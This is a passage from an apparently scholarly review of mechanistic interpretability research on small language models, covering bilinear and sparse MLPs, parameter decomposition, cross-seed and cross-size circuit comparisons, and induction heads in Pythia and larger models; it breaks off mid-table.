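A deeper model is harder to read this way because its later layers take in more than embeddings and copied tokens. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a six-layer bilinear model trained on TinyStories. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features entering and leaving an MLP, then read the connections between them from the weights.

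Their main example is a circuit for negation. When something has gone wrong in a story, words like "bad" and "sad" become likely. After "not", words like "good" and "safe" are likelier instead. The output feature that promotes these good words needs two kinds of input together, features for negation and features that promote bad words. A bilinear layer can compute this kind of "and" with just two eigenvectors of opposite sign, because for any two input strengths $p$ and $q$,

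$$2pq = \tfrac12 (p+q)^2 - \tfrac12 (p-q)^2.$$

If only one input is present, the two squares cancel. The circuit's two largest weights were indeed 0.62 and −0.66, far from the rest. An approximation using only the two directions with these weights correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. The model's weights alone were also no longer enough, because the features come from sparse autoencoders, which learn from the model's activations on text.

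They also directly compared the six-layer story model with 12- and 16-layer bilinear models trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Across the three models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. Compact weights are therefore not peculiar to models trained on children's stories. This shows that the features in these models have similarly simple descriptions, but not that the models share any circuit.

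Nearly all existing models have ordinary MLPs. Pearce and colleagues tried to convert TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by removing the nonlinearity from its MLPs during further training. After 500 million tokens, the converted model predicted web text slightly worse than the original model after 105 million tokens of further training on the same data, but it was still improving. They warn that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably. An explanation of the converted model might therefore not apply to the original.

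### Neurons that have to specialise

In *Sparse Transformer*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues kept the usual kind of neuron but allowed only a few to be active at once. After each MLP computes its activations, a step called TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. When only eight of thousands of neurons can be active, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things would often displace a more suitable one.

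Researchers trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, one for each combination of seven MLP widths and five settings of $K$, the limit on the number of active neurons. One of the five settings had no limit. They measured each model's loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 increased the loss, but making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide offset the increase. All 35 models used the same random seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance.

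For the rest of their experiments they used a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active at any position. To test how interpretable its neurons are, they gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that most activated each of 100 randomly chosen neurons and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4o-mini then used its description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5 per cent for a dense model (one without the TopK limit) with the same loss and 66.7 per cent for an equally wide dense model, so width alone helped only a little.

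Korznikov and colleagues also checked 20 random neurons by hand and found a clear meaning for every one. One responds to loud noises, another to "tired from" followed by an activity, and another to the point near the end of a story where somebody has learned a lesson.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added a similar competition to an eight-layer TinyStories model, but only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer. They found more specialised neurons and more compact circuits than in a standard model, even though overall activity was less sparse. Neurons may therefore be able to specialise without the model being sparse when it runs.

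### The "eat" circuit, and fifteen more

Korznikov and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to a circuit until it could reproduce the prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the original probability. Ablating only those eleven reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value, while ablating eleven random neurons hardly changed it.

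The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. In the first layer, some neurons respond to the tokens "for", "something" and "to".
2. In the first two layers, others respond to hunger and to a named character.
3. In the last three layers, neurons promote verbs, and "eat" in particular.

Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. This is stronger evidence for the label than a list of examples could be.

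They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In all but one of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer kept 95 per cent of the probability, with a median of 12. The results still varied a lot:

| Prompt | Next token | Neurons needed | Share of probability left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 1% |
| "She put on her shoes and ran out the" | door | 49 | 2% |
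| "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 20% |
| "The pirate looked at the map to find the hidden" | treasure | 12 | 61% |
| "She brushed her hair and looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 91% |
| "He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny" | paper | more than 50 | not measured |

Three neurons can produce "mirror", but the model barely needs them, because other neurons support the same answer. In six of the 15 successful cases, ablating the circuit left the answer with about a third or more of its original probability, so the circuit was not the model's only way to reach that answer.

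These circuits have two further limits. The team chose prompts where the model gave its answer a probability of at least 80 per cent, so the circuits reveal little about how it chooses between several reasonable continuations. The team also left attention out of the search. All 40 attention heads kept running while the team switched off the neurons, so the circuit doesn't explain how the information about Jack's hunger reached the last word.

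### Testing the tools on a model with known parts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find features in dense models, but usually have no correct answer to check the results against. The Sparse Transformer provides one because its design makes each MLP output a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. For each real neuron, they found the closest learned feature and measured the cosine similarity between the two output vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity settings and two other training variants,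 each tested with three seeds.

The sparse autoencoder could have represented the true answer exactly, but it found other vectors that reconstruct the activations fairly well and aren't the ones the model uses. A transcoder has to predict the layer's output from its input, which leaves less room for such solutions. But 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder is still far from exact. A transcoder is also built much like the layer it was imitating here, so its advantage might be smaller in an ordinary dense model.

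They also used the same layer to study polysemantic neurons, by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer's 8,192. Each sparse neuron's function ended up mostly in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". A dense neuron's weights resembled the average weights of the sparse neurons it mixed, with a similarity of about 0.6, compared with 0.15 for shuffled weights.

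The superposition hypothesis predicts this when a network has more features than neurons, and here the features were learned from language rather than invented by a researcher. But the dense layer was trained only to copy a sparse layer, so it had to combine the sparse neurons somehow. Ordinary dense models may develop polysemantic neurons in a different way. Every model in these experiments learned from TinyStories, so any conclusion about larger models is indirect.

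### Taking apart a model trained on ordinary text

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents the strongest challenge to the idea that a model must be trained on simple stories to be analysed in detail. Dan Braun, Oliver Clive-Griffin and Lee Sharkey, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, analysed the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model trained on part of the Pile. They split its weights into pieces instead of looking for features in its activations.

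Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The method, called adversarial parameter decomposition, works like this:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces, plus a small remainder.
2. For every position in a text, a second network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1.
3. The method shrinks the unimportant pieces, both at random and in whichever combination damages the output most. It then adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates so that the output changes as little as possible.
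4. It also penalises having many important pieces, so that only a few are needed at each position.

The third step rules out some false explanations. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Removing either one alone would change the output, but removing both does no harm, so both would count as unimportant in a simpler test. Under this method, pieces count as unimportant only if removing any combination of them is harmless, so both count as important.

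The method found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model's 24 weight matrices, which exclude the embeddings. On average, the model uses 205 of them at each position in a text. Many have clear roles. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to "it". The team also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

The pair of pieces that makes the model attend to the previous token spans several attention heads, which affects the usual account of induction. One head in the second layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so most researchers would call it the previous-token head. But removing the pair's contribution cut attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, so ablating only the second-layer head would have missed part of the mechanism.

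The decomposition is still incomplete. The intact model has a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the important pieces raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the model had already reached after about a tenth of its training. The decomposition also fails under a strong attack that searches for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. A 20-step search changed the output moderately, but after 160 steps the output bore almost no relation to the original. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but they leave open how much it should survive.

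Even so, the method got this far on a model trained on ordinary text, so having four layers and a modest width seems to matter more for this kind of analysis than training on simple stories. We don't know whether stories would make the analysis even easier. Braun and colleagues also decomposed a smaller SimpleStories model, but the only result they report for it is that the method did not use more pieces when given more. The same was true of the Pile model and every other model they tried.

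### Sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead of the activations (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss, and the one for closing strings had only nine connections.

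They worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. One counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, even when no part of the model was removed. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than reproducing known answers, because nobody had seen the mistake before it was predicted.

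Training sparse models is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best dense ones, so they are also trying to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. The results are preliminary. It also remains difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a size still within the range of tiny story models.

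### What "fully analysable" has meant so far

Nobody has yet fully explained even a five-layer story model. The 15 successful circuits in the Sparse Transformer together contain at most 207 different neurons, about half a per cent of the model's 40,960. A researcher could label the rest automatically, but the labels wouldn't show how the neurons work together or what the attention heads do.

A bigram table covers every token in a model's vocabulary but ignores context. Parameter decomposition covers the weight matrices in every layer, but not the embeddings, which hold more than half of the decomposed model's parameters. The team has also traced only a few behaviours through the pieces, and the pieces don't fully reproduce the model. In practice, "fully analysable" has meant that researchers can examine any part of a tiny story model and find a circuit for most of the prompts they choose.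 That is useful for comparing models, which requires one well-understood mechanism rather than a complete account.

A stricter test would be to give someone only the explanation and see if they could rebuild the model. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) applies this test to small transformers whose weights come from written code instead of training. Models rebuilt from 200-word descriptions solved every hidden test case on simple algorithmic tasks and lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on language tasks. Those models were designed to be understood, but a trained story model has no such design to recover, and a 200-word description of one would probably leave out most of what it does.

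## When do two models of different sizes have the same mechanism?

Suppose a researcher has found the heads that a tiny story model uses to recall a character's name, and wants to know whether Pythia-410M recalls names in the same way. Looking up heads with the same numbers won't work in the larger model, or even in a second copy of the small model trained from another seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. There is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job again after retraining, but the claim about layer 4 might carry over because layers come in a fixed order.

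### Levels of agreement

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond: their function, their position, when they develop, how they connect to other parts of the model, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. Trott considers function the minimum requirement, and probably the only strictly necessary one. But "function" can mean what a model outputs, how it computes the output, or what breaks when a part is removed, and two models can match on one of these without matching on the others. The table lists these three meanings separately.

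| Level | Two models agree if | Does a claim of recurrence need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | they give the same answers on the same task | Yes, but it proves little alone |
| Kind of component | the same type of part does the work, such as attention heads | Not strictly |
| Algorithm | their parts carry out the same steps | Yes |
| Causal role | ablating the matching parts damages the same behaviour | Yes |
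| Position | the matching parts sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth | No |
| Development | the matching parts form at a similar point in training | No |

Causal role matters because an attention pattern can suggest an algorithm that the model doesn't use. In Eldan and Li's model, for example, a head attended to "banana" while the model correctly wrote "park". Ablation isn't enough to show that two models have the same mechanism either, because removing the parts that do a task breaks it whatever steps those parts were carrying out. Agreement in position or development only makes a claim more convincing.

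Two models can give the same answer using different algorithms. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", GPT-2 and Pythia models both answer "Mary". Earlier studies found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this, while all tested sizes of Pythia use another. Sun and Toneva (2026) used this difference in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* to check a general test of whether two models share an algorithm.

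The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task, and then compared the internal activations of the models and their variants. If models A and B share an algorithm, A's variants should on average be no closer to A than B is, and the score is near 1. If A's variants are always closer to A than B is, the score is 0.

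Pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, so a researcher interested in this task could study the smaller one. The method also distinguished between transformers that Sun and Toneva had programmed by hand to solve the same puzzle in different ways. They couldn't explain why some pairs from different families scored higher than expected. They also had to know each model's circuit before they could make the variants. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in design and training text as well as size, so the low score between families isn't an effect of size.

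### Six seeds of one story model

Models that differ only in their seed can differ in their circuits as well as their answers. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a story model with 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads each from six seeds. Nine in ten training sequences were ordinary stories. The rest contained a sentence such as "The secret code is" followed by one of 512 codewords, then some filler and a question asking for the code. All six models learned to retrieve the codeword.

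To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how varied each head's output was at the question. For one head, the outputs on 2,000 examples form a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the outputs spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the head's participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

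This ratio is roughly the number of directions the head uses. It is near 1 for a head that writes much the same thing whatever the codeword, and high for a head that fetches the codeword, because that head writes something different for each one. Xu ranked the heads by how much their ratio changed while the model was learning the task.

In the seed called s42, four heads in the first layer stood out, numbered 3, 6, 14 and 15. Their ratios rose from about 2 to more than 20 between training steps 400 and 1,000. These heads also attended to the codeword 42 to 95 times as strongly as to an average other position. Xu then ablated them after 4,000 steps:

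| First-layer heads ablated in s42 | Retrieval accuracy | Accuracy on harder inputs | Loss on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 22.1% | 1.706 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 15.1% | 12.9% | 1.823 |
| 15 only | 59.6% | 17.9% | 1.725 |
| 3 only | 83.1% | 21.7% | 1.712 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7, as a control | 84.7% | 34.0% | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 13.2% | 3.963 |

The four chosen heads are necessary for retrieval in this model, while the control heads are not. Ablating either group raised the loss on stories by about the same amount, so the extra damage from ablating the chosen heads is specific to retrieval. The chosen heads also seem to compensate for one another. Ablating them one at a time reduced retrieval by a total of 37 percentage points, but ablating all four together reduced it by 69.

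The same ranking picked different heads in every seed:

| Seed | Number of heads picked | Layers, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| s42 | 4 | 1 |
| s271 | 4 | 7 and 8 |
| s149 | 5 | 7 and 8 |
| s256 | 5 | 6, 7 and 8 |
| s123 | 6 | 6, 7 and 8 |
| s314 | 5 | 6 and 8 |

These models all have the same size, design and training text, and all do the task, but the selected heads are at opposite ends of the network.

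The results are less clear on whether s42's heads matter in other seeds. Xu reports in the summary figure's caption that ablating one seed's heads has no effect in another, but the table for s271 contradicts this. Ablating s271's own four heads reduced accuracy from 52.6 to 27.3 per cent, and ablating the heads with the same numbers as s42's reduced it to 25.1 per cent. In the main text, Xu agrees with the table and concludes that both seeds use these first-layer heads, with s271 recruiting extra heads in the last two layers. The table is probably more reliable, because the caption's figures for s42 don't match the ablation table either.

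But the two seeds may not share these heads. Since head numbers are arbitrary, two independent seeds would have only a one in 1,820 chance of using the same four heads out of 16. A likelier explanation is that s271 depends on many of its first-layer heads, and that ablating almost any four would hurt retrieval. Xu's random control for s271 took heads only from the last two layers, so it can't rule this out. The ranking also separates heads less well in s271. The ratios of its picked heads changed by 9 to 11, and the only limit Xu gives for its first-layer heads is that none changed by more than 11.

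Models trained with different seeds may also use different algorithms. A first-layer head has access only to individual tokens and their positions, so the head in s42 may attend to any word on the list of 512 codewords. A head in layer 7 could use the output of earlier layers to attend to the word that followed "The secret code is". Xu measured only s42's attention patterns. One test would be to put a second codeword elsewhere in the story and see which models then answer incorrectly.

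Two seeds are too few to link a circuit's shape to how well it generalises. Xu suggests that s271's broader circuit helps it generalise, because it reached 66 per cent on harder inputs, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, compared with 33 per cent for s42. This comparison depends heavily on when training stops. At step 800, s42 had scored 93.9 per cent on the same test. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026), an earlier paper on the same setup, found that this accuracy swings widely during training, between 40 and 78 per cent in s42 and between 20 and 67 per cent in s271. Both models ended below 20 per cent.

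All six are story models, so the experiment shows how much chance matters at this size but provides no direct evidence about larger models. Xu also applied the method to models with 124 million parameters or more, but used only one seed of each.

### Chance variation also depends on size

Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured how much attention heads vary between seeds at several model sizes in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). They trained 50 copies each of models with two, four and eight layers, and five copies of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, all on web text. They compared each head's attention pattern with those of the heads in the same layer of every other copy, took the highest similarity from each copy, and averaged these. A score of 1 means that every copy has a head with an identical pattern.

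In an eight-layer model, the score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were usually the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Chance differences seen in a two-layer model would therefore be a poor guide to those in a 12-layer one. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent without noticeably changing how well the models predicted text.

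The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did. The computation may be split differently among the heads in each copy while their combined output stays similar, which would help explain why models with different heads behave alike.

Residual streams are hard to compare because two models trained from different random seeds can represent the same features along different directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one Pythia-70M seed and found that they reconstructed other seeds' activations worse than a constant average would have. But after McCann applied the rotation that best aligned two seeds' activations, the same autoencoders worked almost as well on the second seed as on the first. Without the rotation, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the seeds had learned different features.

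A rotation can only line up two models of equal width. Pythia-410M is twice as wide as Pythia-70M, so comparing their features requires some other mapping, and a flexible enough mapping could make unrelated features look alike.

McCann also applied a very strict standard for sameness to tiny models trained to match brackets. The effects of ablating each part in one seed had to correlate above 0.99 with the effects in another, but the actual correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. When two seeds of the same model fail a test, a failure between models of different sizes is not evidence that size changed the mechanism.

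### Previous-token heads across Pythia sizes

Trott tested the proposed levels on previous-token heads, which he calls "1-back" heads, in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For each head and each sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott averaged the attention $A_{t,t-1}$ from each token $t$ to the one just before it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1}.$$

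A head that always looks one token back scores 1. Trott recorded the highest score in each model at 16 points during training.

Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens, at every size. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The shared timing is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

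Position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their positions agreed little between sizes. A researcher with one seed of each size could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of size.

Previous-token attention began earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak in larger models than in smaller ones. Using nine seeds per size, Trott showed that these differences were larger than chance variation would explain. However, the higher peak may partly reflect the number of heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike. Comparing the average of the top few per cent of heads would be fairer.

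This directly compares models of different sizes trained on the same text, but it includes no story models and covers only attention patterns. Trott points out that only an intervention such as ablation could show what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

### Circuits that only look different

Two circuits can look different even when they come from the same model and do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) gave five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task made of unrelated words. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should produce the target. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency band, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth used a natural mixture.

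A program found the circuits by starting from all the connections between a model's heads and MLPs and removing each one that made little difference to the output. Three searches for each model and version gave 75 circuits in total.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands shared an average of only 37 per cent of their combined connections. Repeated searches within one band, using fresh examples, produced circuits that shared only 38 per cent, so most of the apparent difference between bands came from the search. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

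Makou and colleagues then tested what the circuits do:

- Connections found for only one band helped on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, connections shared by at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.
- In the same models, they copied the activations at the last word from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

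The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72 per cent on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues say this is because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. Pythia-70M is also a weak test, since it often fails the task even when intact.

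To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to give a memorised answer. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers, and that giving memorised answers depended on the MLPs in those layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. This time, connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

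Makou and colleagues varied the input to one model at a time, so they did not test whether models of different sizes share a mechanism. But if two searches in the same model can find circuits that overlap by 38 per cent, a low overlap between a story model and a Pythia model is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

How finely researchers define a circuit also affects the comparison. Makou and colleagues tested the core of parts common to all five versions. When they kept all of those parts' outgoing connections, instead of only the ones the search had selected, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit described as a list of heads can therefore seem more complete than one described as a list of connections, so a comparison between sizes should use the same kind of description for both models.

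### A rule for comparing sizes

These experiments suggest a procedure for checking whether models of different sizes have the same mechanism. The researcher first describes the mechanism by what its parts do, such as "fetches the codeword that followed an earlier phrase", then searches each model for parts that do this, without assuming where they are. The researcher then ablates those parts and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random parts in the same layers. Inputs on which two candidate algorithms would give different answers can show whether the models follow the same steps. The researcher repeats all this with several seeds at each size, and attributes a difference to size only if it is larger than the differences between seeds.

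Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a guide to comparing circuits across GPT-2 sizes, follows part of this procedure. It matches heads by their role and relative depth, then checks that the matched heads perform equally well on the task. But it treats an overlap below 30 per cent as a sign that a circuit is specific to one size. A fixed threshold is risky because the overlap between seeds, or between two searches of one model, may be just as low.

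Without the last step, a difference between seeds can be mistaken for an effect of model size. In Xu's five story models other than s42, the picked heads are all in layers 6 to 8. Someone who had trained only s42, and then found that a larger model retrieves codewords in its late layers, might conclude that retrieval moves deeper as models grow, even though a different seed could account for the whole difference.

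Claiming that a mechanism is absent takes more evidence than claiming it is present. One model with a working induction head proves that models of that size can have one, but a single model may lack it by chance. Researchers rarely have several seeds of a large model, so they often have to estimate chance variation from smaller models. The results of Bali and colleagues suggest that these estimates will be too low, at least for attention heads in the middle layers.

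## Which mechanisms recur in Pythia and larger models?

Researchers have found induction heads in models with about 3 million parameters and in models with 20 billion. Previous-token heads and the circuits for several simple tasks also recur across model sizes. But most of these models were trained on ordinary text and none on synthetic stories, so the evidence that tiny story models share these mechanisms is indirect. The table shows the extent of the evidence.

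| Mechanism | Smallest model | Largest model | Main test | Any trained on synthetic stories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | About 3 million | OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion active) | Attention to the preceding token | No |
| Induction heads | About 3 million | InternLM2-20B | Attention on random tokens with repeats | No |
| Copying the indirect object's name | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Pythia-2.8B | Swapping activations between two versions of a prompt | No |
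| Number comparison | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B | Finding the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of performance | No |
| Successor heads (one study of Pythia) | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B | Whether a head's weights promote the next item in a series | No |
| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B | Finding the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of performance | No |
| Filler-gap sentences | Pythia-1B | Gemma 3 12B | Swapping activations between two versions of a sentence | No |

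### Four tasks on the Pythia ladder

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks that small models can learn:

- Indirect objects: in the sentence about John, Mary and the store, the drink should go to "Mary".
- Number comparison: a war that began in 1732 should end in a later year, so "17" should continue with a number above 32.
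- Pronouns: "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he".
- Agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are".

To find a circuit, they estimated how much the output would change if each connection carried activations from a slightly altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

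The models learned each task after training on a similar amount of text, whatever their size. Pythia-70M never learned the indirect-object task and generally did worse than the rest, but the other models ended at about the same level. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as Pythia-160M.

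The attention heads that support the tasks also formed at similar times. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

Tigges and colleagues examined the indirect-object circuit most closely. In Pythia it has three steps:

1. Induction heads, and duplicate-token heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, detect that "John" has already occurred.
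2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, the team measured how much of the total effect came from the expected kinds of head. The share was generally above 50 per cent in the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The larger models' circuits included duplicate-token heads, but the circuit in Pythia-160M did not.

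In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they help. This agrees with Sun and Toneva's finding that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B do the task in equivalent ways, while GPT-2 and Pythia don't. On this task, design and training text seem to matter more than size.

A very small model can also do the task without these steps. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with two attention heads, trained only on a symbolic version of the task. The model solves this version perfectly by adding the two heads' outputs. So a tiny story model that correctly predicts Mary gets the drink doesn't necessarily have Pythia's circuit.

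### Successor heads and the size of circuits

Number comparison relies partly on successor heads, which Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described in *Successor Heads*. A successor head raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". To find them in Pythia, Tigges and colleagues multiplied out each head's weights to see which outputs it promotes for a given input. They tested numbers, days and months, and counted how often the correct next item scored highest.

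Different heads can do this job at different points in training. Pythia-160M's main successor head, in the sixth layer, lost the behaviour late in training as a head in the last layer gained it, but the model's performance on number comparison hardly changed. The evidence that models of different sizes share a mechanism is weaker for number comparison than for identifying indirect objects, because the team didn't measure each step of the circuit at every size. The circuits for pronouns and agreement depend mostly on MLPs, whose role is harder to describe.

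Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of heads and MLPs in its circuit was 0.9 for number comparison, 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations come from at most six model sizes, so only the 0.9 is clearly more than chance. Some growth is unsurprising, since Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 attention heads and Pythia-70M has 48. Tigges and colleagues found that more heads share the same role in larger models.

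This is direct evidence about model size, but it covers one model family and only simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may not show the same consistency.

### Induction heads from 3 million to 20 billion parameters

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks previous-token and induction scores in models with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The paper defines the induction score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, but an induction head attends to the token after that copy. This may just be an error in the text, but it makes the evidence at this size slightly weaker.

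At 50 million parameters the evidence is clear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained a two-layer model of this size on a billion tokens of web text, and it formed induction heads. They also trained models with 125 and 350 million parameters and examined existing ones with up to 7 billion. Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form. What mattered was the number of texts in each training batch, $B$, and the length of each text in tokens, $C$. The number of tokens a model reads before induction heads begin to form is roughly

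$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}.$$

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values, and three seeds gave similar results in each of six settings. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 820 million tokens, or 390 training steps. Because this estimate marks only the start of formation, it fits reasonably well with Tigges and colleagues, who saw the heads soon after 2 billion tokens.

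*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies the standard test with repeated random tokens to the largest models in the table. In Llama-3-8B, about 3 per cent of heads put at least 0.3 of their attention on the token that an induction head should attend to, and a few put up to 0.98 there. InternLM2-20B also has heads with high scores.

In a replication included in Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT2-XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B. The original TinyStories models also use the GPT-Neo architecture, which should allow induction heads in models with at least two layers.

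### How few heads carry induction

Xu ablated heads in six models trained on web text or the Pile, rather than relying on attention scores alone. The largest, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair of tokens, A then B, and ended with a second A. The model had to predict B. In most of the models, Xu ablated every head whose attention to B was at least 50 times a baseline.

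| Model | Heads ablated | Accuracy when intact | After ablation | After ablating random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% | not reported |
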